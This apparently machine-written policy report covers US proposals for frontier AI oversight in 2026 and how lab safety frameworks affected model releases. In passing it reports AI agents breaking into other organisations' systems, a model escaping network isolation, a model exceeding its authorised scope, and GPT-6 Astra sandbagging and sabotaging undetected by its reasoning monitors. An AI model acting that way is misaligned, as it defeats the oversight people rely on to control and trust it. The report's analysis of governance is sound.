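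### The White House accord

Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on 29 September, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

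The signatories agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a further passage stating that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

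Members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and set dates. By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced a process for its controls. The companies committed to having minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each also "will aim" to have its board committee meet by that day to review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

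The dates will make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises. But none of the four layers requires a company to hold back a model when its auditor finds that the controls are failing, and none gives the government a say over a release. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, has made a similar criticism of voluntary AI standards in general. He argues that with voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard", and notes that international standards bodies in banking worked because countries faced real consequences for ignoring them.

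### Proposals for a gate with legal force

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his order. Under the blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued for compulsory testing by a government agency or authorised private organisations, and for a government power to block or reverse a deployment. He would limit that power to risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

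In July, after the Fable 5 suspension, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that the American securities industry funds and the government oversees. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board. TechCentral reports that laboratories would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded favourably within a day.

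Anthropic then drafted a bill based on its ideas and shared it privately with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a much narrower power than the one in Amodei's June essay. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The judge could act only on a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

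On 30 November, Amodei went further than the draft, in the essay in which he announced Anthropic's own delay. He set out five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier developers:

1. Developers would assess risk when they begin training a new frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as at release.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
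3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors do at large banks.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators could stop the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

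Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers the fifth rule to a cap on computing power and wants a qualified agency to set the thresholds. He gives no values for them.

| Proposal | Who tests? | Who can block? | On what standard? | What if the tester is late? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order (June 2026) | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nobody | Secret | The government's access lasts 30 days at most |
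| OpenAI's blueprint (June 2026) | CAISI | Nobody | "Severe risk", without a definition | The developer may release |
| Hassabis's standards body (July 2026) | The body, with money from the laboratories | Nobody at first; later, a model that failed could not go on the US market | The body's tests of cyber, biological and deception or agent risks | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft bill (autumn 2026) | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, if the department asks | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Unclear, but only a court order stops a model |
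| Amodei's principles (November 2026) | Government agencies or licensed third parties | Regulators | Unacceptable risk, or ability that outruns safety | Unclear for tests; an agency could extend the 60- to 90-day wait |

Anthropic's draft also differs on state law from the principles of the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Three weeks after Baker Botts described the draft, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". The exceptions may include the areas where the draft would override state rules, but Amodei would have to say which areas he meant.

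Zvi Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that the first two would change much. The major laboratories already assess their models and hire outside testers, so a law that required only those steps would mostly confirm current practice. He does not see how to specify a risk report that a reluctant company could not easily game. His objection is weaker against the parts that let a regulator block a release, but those depend on what counts as an "unacceptable" risk.

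Several other proposals are before Congress, including the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. Congress had passed none of them by early December, and Democrats take control in January 2027, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

### A deadline and an understaffed tester

Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) closely reads OpenAI's blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and focuses on what happens if CAISI misses its testing deadline. CAISI's evaluation would be compulsory, but the developer could then release its model without it. The requirement therefore "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". A government could weaken it by cutting the agency's staff, without changing the law.

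Suppose, for illustration, that five laboratories each release a frontier model every ten weeks, which makes 26 models a year, and that one team of testers needs four weeks for each. The team can test 13 models a year, so half of all models would be released before it had finished testing them. If the law instead required testing before release, the backlog would grow by 13 models a year. A second team would be enough only if the releases were evenly spaced.

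The rule for late tests also affects whether developers want the agency to be well funded. If a developer can release a model when the test is late, it loses nothing when the agency has too few staff. If the developer must wait, it has a strong reason to lobby for a well-funded agency, but officials can hold back a model indefinitely by working slowly. A reasonable compromise would let the tester extend the deadline once, with written reasons, and require a court order for any further delay.

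More staff would not solve every problem. Khan points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement, two of the main risks in OpenAI's blueprint. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop methods for this with the companies it will test. Some existing methods, such as the laboratory trials Anthropic used for biological risk, are also too slow for a 30-day window, so a tester with that deadline would rely mainly on quick tests, as the companies do.

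OpenAI wants the federal law to replace state laws such as SB 53, which are already in force. Khan also warns that if Congress overrode those laws before CAISI had working test methods, developers would for a time face neither state laws nor working federal tests. Khan questions the plan to build up a private industry of assessors, because with only about five frontier laboratories, a government team might be faster and more independent.

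### Incumbents, politics and foreign models

Large companies wrote most of these proposals and could benefit from them. The rules in Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Such limits exempt start-ups until they grow. Khan compares the audits and tests in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a company reaches just as it tries to join the leaders. The burden on that company would depend on where the threshold is set and who pays for the tests, and the blueprint settles neither. The leaders would also have the most technical knowledge to offer an agency that keeps revising its standards, so the standards could come to favor them.

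The government could also misuse a power to block. The Fable 5 order came during what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called a bitter four-month standoff between the administration and Anthropic. The timing does not show that politics motivated the order, since Amazon's report was another possible reason and Commerce lifted the controls within weeks. But because Lutnick gave no reasons, Anthropic's customers could not rule out a political motive. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that the government could now use export controls against any laboratory "that becomes inconvenient".

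That danger would remain under Hassabis's standards body, because the Commerce Department would keep its export powers and could still act outside the body's process. The body would test models against a published protocol and handle later flaws in an orderly way, which might have spared Fable 5's users a sudden shutdown. Anthropic's draft bill appears to offer more protection, because officials would have to persuade a judge. They would probably have failed to get an order against Fable 5 on the evidence Anthropic has described. The high threshold for an order obviously benefits Anthropic, and it would also prevent a judge from stopping a model that made many smaller attacks easier, or one whose danger was serious but not imminent.

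None of the proposals fully deals with developers abroad. Hassabis wants his rules to apply to every frontier model, including foreign models and those with public weights. The United States could forbid American companies to sell or host a foreign model that had not passed, but it could not make a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek or Zhipu submit a model for testing. No authority can recall weights that people have already downloaded. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, people who lost access to Fable 5 in June could have used Kimi K2.7 to produce the disputed code.

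Amodei's answer is to limit what Chinese developers can build. He would combine domestic rules with controls on exports of advanced chips and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, and he believes the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. The June order also drew complaints from other countries, because it cut off customers worldwide and no other government was consulted. Some European lawmakers called the power a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to develop its own AI. The board in Hassabis's plan would include experts, American officials, companies and open-source developers, but no foreign governments.

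## What the frameworks did in actual releases, 2025 and 2026

Judging whether a framework changed a release means comparing what its rules required with what the company did. A company can hold a model back when no rule requires it, or obey a rule by adding safeguards without moving the launch date. Both happened in 2025 and 2026. In other cases, companies launched models without the safety reports they had promised.

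### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards unless staff could show that it was well short of being able to significantly help a novice make a biological or similar weapon.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes an experiment that measured this help. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25 percent for the control group, 42 percent for the Sonnet 4 group and 63 percent for the Opus 4 group.

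Anthropic divided each model's score by the control group's and called the result uplift. It had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Sonnet 4's uplift was 1.70 and Opus 4's was 2.53.

By that measure alone, Opus 4 was within the acceptable range. Anthropic nevertheless considered the result too close to the limit to rule out the danger. Its caution was reasonable, because the control group's score and the Opus 4 group's score each had a margin of 13 points either way. At the extremes, the uplift could be as low as about 1.3 (50/38) or as high as about 6.3 (76/12), a range that includes both of Anthropic's limits. There were also reasons to think the danger was smaller, since every participant made critical mistakes and writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory.

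Other tests gave similar results. Anthropic gave the models two long virology tasks. On each, a score below 50 percent would suggest that a model was safe, and a score above 80 percent would suggest that it had reached the threshold. Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one and 72 percent on the other. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, though it still made critical errors.

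Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 and left Sonnet 4 at the lower ASL-2 standard. Sonnet 4's scores on the virology tasks, 55 and 63.5 percent, were in the range where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation, so the company relied on other results to clear it.

Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 for Opus 4 once staff could not rule out the danger, although the company called its decision a "precautionary, provisional action". It had used its discretion earlier, when it decided that an uplift of 2.53 was too close to 2.8.

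The launch does not appear to have been late. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began implementing the standard before any model needed it, because it expected that a coming model might. The safeguards included filters that block dangerous uses in real time and more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks afterwards. They blocked every harmful answer when staff repeated their biology-related test requests. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had made the security half of the standard less demanding by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered.

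In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) completed a pilot report on the risk that Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work, and METR reviewed it. Anthropic's policy did not require the report, because Opus 4 had not crossed the upper threshold for automated research.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said in the *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

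OpenAI chose to apply the new rating as a precaution. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the system card by the newsletter AI Lab Watch, notes that the model did about as well as earlier ones such as o3 on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. Once the rating applied, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misuse and stronger security.

Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusing requests that might help someone produce a biological weapon and flagging suspicious ones for expert review. It quoted an OpenAI researcher who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without these safeguards.

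AI Lab Watch points out that this was the first time OpenAI's claim of safety rested on its safeguards and not just on the model's limited capabilities. Outsiders therefore had more reason to ask whether the safeguards worked. But the review found that OpenAI had not said whether its High security controls were in place, and that outsiders could not practically check such a claim.

OpenAI gave its next major model the same precautionary rating, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5*, and later gave GPT-5.3-Codex a precautionary rating for cybersecurity. The precaution had become routine, and OpenAI could apply it without delaying a launch because it already had most of the safeguards.

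### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to partner organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work. It was the first finished model that Anthropic had decided not to release generally since it began publishing system cards. In testing, the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

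A footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, the danger that worried the company most. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low in the areas the policy did cover. It thought the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would be low, with substantial uncertainty, even if it released the model to everyone. Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

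Anthropic's policy would have allowed it to put Mythos Preview on general sale. In *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, one side took the footnote to mean that the policy had failed to control the release. A commenter replied that Anthropic had identified a specific danger of a different kind and responded to it. Both readings are fair, because the company acted cautiously but its main safety document played no part in the decision.

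The policy did impose a smaller duty when Anthropic publicly deployed Mythos Preview. Anthropic had to publish a discussion of how the model changed the risks, because it was significantly more capable than the models in the last risk report. Anthropic included this discussion in the system card and published a separate report on alignment risk.

*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that these came too late, because some partners had used the model well before 7 April. Whether they did depends on what counts as public deployment. Anthropic treated the 7 April release to selected organisations as public, and the critic sees no principled reason to treat earlier access by similar organisations differently. The critic's best guess is that Anthropic would defend the distinction by pointing out that about 40 more organisations received access that day. The dispute is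 about the timing of a document, and nobody claims that the policy required Anthropic to withhold the model from the earlier partners.

The limit probably had a commercial cost. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. Anthropic's staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review, the company's first of its kind. Anthropic released a model of that class, Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. The interval was about three and a half months, close to Amodei's figure if he counted from internal use.

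### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework, unlike Anthropic's, had a rule for cyberattacks, and Astra was the first model that might have reached its highest level, Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. It had not yet classified the model (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*), but it restricted work on Astra and planned tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations.

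In its 1 September post, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level and concluded that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It therefore never publicly described Astra as a Critical model whose safeguards were too weak for release. The release began two days after the post and 27 days after OpenAI's first warning. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it did not give the original launch date, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the rule delayed the release.

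The evidence for releasing Astra went beyond the refusal and hacking tests that showed large improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol. In one evaluation, OpenAI tested how Astra responded when an automated reviewer blocked an action, and Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors still flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour, but about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

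OpenAI also let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first, with wider access for defenders to follow. Automated monitors check Astra's reasoning and actions whenever a customer's task uses tools, and they can stop the task. OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

One finding counted against releasing Astra. OpenAI reported that the model was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes completed acts of sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI said it had seen this mostly when it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

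That argument is reasonable, but the finding weakens two kinds of evidence. OpenAI's second line of defence included monitors that read a model's reasoning, and safety tests can be less reliable when a model can underperform undetected. The Preparedness Framework sets no threshold for how easy a model must be to monitor, so the decline could affect the decision only through OpenAI's overall judgement of the safeguards.

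The framework barred a release until OpenAI itself judged the safeguards sufficient, so the company decided how long to wait.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. As of 18 November, OpenAI was still holding it back, saying it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

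The framework may have required this delay. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards against its own unauthorised actions as well as against misuse, and OpenAI had relied on Astra's tendency to stay within its authorised scope when it approved that release. The case for releasing a successor that did this less reliably would have been weaker. But OpenAI referred to "safety standards" without identifying a particular rule, and the report came eight days after a model in training had escaped its network isolation. OpenAI might have postponed the launch because of that incident, whatever its framework required.

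Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and limited access at first, according to 9to5Google. Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level needs an approved safety case before general release. A limited launch would fit that rule, but it does not alone establish that Argon had reached a threshold, since companies also start with a few customers to find faults or because they lack the computing power to serve everyone. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Anthropic's policy proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google rolled out between mid-October and 18 November, so any caution at Google did not stop it from releasing models quickly.

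### Anthropic's hold on general release

Press accounts differ on what Anthropic stopped in November 2026. Johnson quotes an essay in which Amodei wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models (pushing back some model launches)". The pause was to last until Anthropic had improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, because they were not yet good enough for more capable models.

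The six weeks that Johnson's summary gives for the hold is the length of the separate delay in pretraining. Amodei set a condition for ending the hold rather than a date. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes a hold on "some" frontier models, and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* mentions only the postponed launches. In the essay, "some" refers to the launches that Anthropic had pushed back, while the hold applies to new frontier models in general.

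The hold covers only general release. Customers can keep using the models already on sale, and Anthropic could presumably still give a new model to vetted organisations, as it did with Mythos Preview. Amodei did not define "frontier" in the passage, so the company can decide whether the hold applies to a smaller new model.

It is also unclear when the hold began. A CNN report carried by Scripps News said that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, and Freedom Bunker dates the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November. If the hold began after those releases, it had lasted at most three weeks when Amodei announced it. If it began earlier, Anthropic must have exempted Fable 5.2 or considered its filters adequate for that model.

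Amodei did not say that the Responsible Scaling Policy required the hold, although the policy commits Anthropic to maintaining certain protections and weak classifiers could in principle break that commitment. He compared the classifiers with a standard that "we believe more capable models require", which suggests that the company was making a judgement about future models. Outsiders do not know what standard the classifiers failed to meet, so when the hold ends they will not be able to tell whether Anthropic has met it.

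### Reports that came late

In 2025, three companies released prominent models without a safety report at launch. Publishing the reports was among the easiest of their promises to keep, because it did not require solving a technical problem or withholding a product.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users of its Gemini app within days. It had agreed in the White House commitments to publish a report on each significant new public release, but it did not publish a model card until 16 April. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. This explanation relied on the experimental label, which made little difference to the public because they could use the model either way.

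OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get a system card because it was not a frontier model. This was a better explanation than Google's, since OpenAI already sold more capable models and its framework's duties centre on frontier models. But OpenAI itself decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and a developer that can make that decision can choose which models need a report.

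xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and presented it as the most capable model in the world. It published a model card on 20 August, six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company on safety, said after the launch that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, the company had results and had not published them. It had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but the framework those commitments called for was still a draft when Grok 4 came out.

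Under California's SB 53, a large developer could no longer avoid publishing a report at launch by calling a widely available frontier model experimental.

### The cases compared

| Release | Rule or promise that applied | What the company did | Required or chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards unless staff could show the model was well below the weapons threshold | Released it with ASL-3 safeguards | Required, after a cautious finding |
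| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Safeguards for a model rated High | Rated it High as a precaution and added safeguards | The company chose the rating; the framework then required the safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A published discussion of the risks | Limited it to selected partners | Chosen, by Anthropic's own account |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Sufficient safeguards for a model rated Critical | Restricted work from 7 August, released it on 3 September and limited cyber uses | Safeguards required; the company judged when they were sufficient |
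| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | An approved safety case, if it had reached a Critical Capability Level | Limited access at first | Not established |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Sufficient safeguards, if rated Critical | Shelved the October release | Possibly required |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, November 2026 | No rule that Amodei cited | Paused general release until its classifiers improve | Apparently chosen |
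| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | A report on each significant release | Published a model card three weeks late | The company did not keep the promise at launch |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | A report, if the release was significant | Published no system card | OpenAI said none was due |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | A public framework under the Seoul commitments | Published a model card and a final framework in August | The company missed the deadline for the framework |

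### Did the rules cause the outcomes?

A rule caused a delay or a safeguard only if the company would have acted differently without it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Astra allow a rough comparison, because both models could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. OpenAI had a written threshold for that ability and Anthropic did not, yet both companies restricted access. Anthropic's restriction was tighter, since the public could not use Mythos Preview at all, while OpenAI began a broad release of Astra within four weeks of its first warning.

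This suggests that a company worried enough about a danger will act without a rule, but it does not show that OpenAI's rule was useless. The companies had different safeguards available, and OpenAI had five more months to learn from earlier models. The framework may also have led OpenAI to test Astra for the ability sooner, or to disclose its concern before the tests were complete.

Security incidents are another explanation for the delays of 2026. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face less than four weeks before the company's first warning about Astra. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training and called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI maintained that Astra played no part in the attack, but it used lessons from it to prepare Astra's release.

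Anthropic also reacted strongly to intrusions by its own models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing new product features for a time. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work. Anthropic created these strict conditions in response to events, and they took effect immediately.

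In August, while OpenAI was slowing work on Astra, Anthropic argued that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The different responses are some evidence that the documents matter, because OpenAI's framework had a rule about Critical cyber capability and Anthropic's policy had nothing equivalent. But OpenAI's agents had also just attacked Hugging Face, which may also explain why it slowed down.

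Government pressure could explain some of the later caution. After the government moved to restrict GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 in June 2026, any company with a model that was good at hacking had reason to limit it before officials did. The June restrictions cannot explain the decision on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months earlier, or the safeguards that the companies added in 2025.

Limited computing power is harder to rule out. OpenAI acknowledged that monitoring Astra's tool use for customers had a "significant compute cost". A company short of chips would also want to start with fewer users, and it could truthfully give safety as one of its reasons. None of the public explanations for these releases includes enough detail about capacity to separate the effect of safety concerns from that of a chip shortage.

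Sceptics suspect that companies sometimes present ordinary delays as restraint. Freedom Bunker quotes a social media user who accused Anthropic of missing its pretraining schedule and then "rebranding" the delay. The hold on general release could draw the same suspicion, since Anthropic has not published the launch dates it pushed back. However, a listed company has reasons not to invent a hold. Anthropic's prospectus, as Freedom Bunker describes it, called a continuous schedule of overlapping releases essential to staying at the frontier, so it is awkward to tell investors that launches have slipped because the filters are not good enough. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced into a decision in ways that are not obvious.

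Company disclosures also skew the evidence. Companies usually announce safeguards and delays that make them look careful, and have less reason to describe a meeting where a safety team was refused more time or a threshold that staff interpreted generously. System cards record many models that passed without extra measures, as Sonnet 4 did, but readers seldom have enough evidence to tell a correct pass from a lenient one. Disclosures can also understate a company's caution. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee had delayed models many times by asking for information, which implies that some delays never became public.

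The frameworks explain the safeguards of 2025 better than they explain the delays of 2026. Anthropic started building its ASL-3 protections before it had a model that needed them, and no incident or government order explains the timing. The protections matched a standard it had already published. OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT agent although the model's test scores had hardly changed. That makes sense if the company was applying a written category and is difficult to explain otherwise. In both cases, someone who had read the framework beforehand and knew the finding could have predicted the main safeguards.

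The same reader could not have predicted the limit on Mythos Preview or the November hold from Anthropic's policy. With Astra, the reader would have expected a delay but could not have estimated its length. Companies could make delays easier to judge by recording a planned launch date with an outside assessor and stating, for each delay, which rule applied and what result would end it. OpenAI and Anthropic already have evaluators inside their companies who could keep this record, so neither would have to publish its commercial plans in advance.
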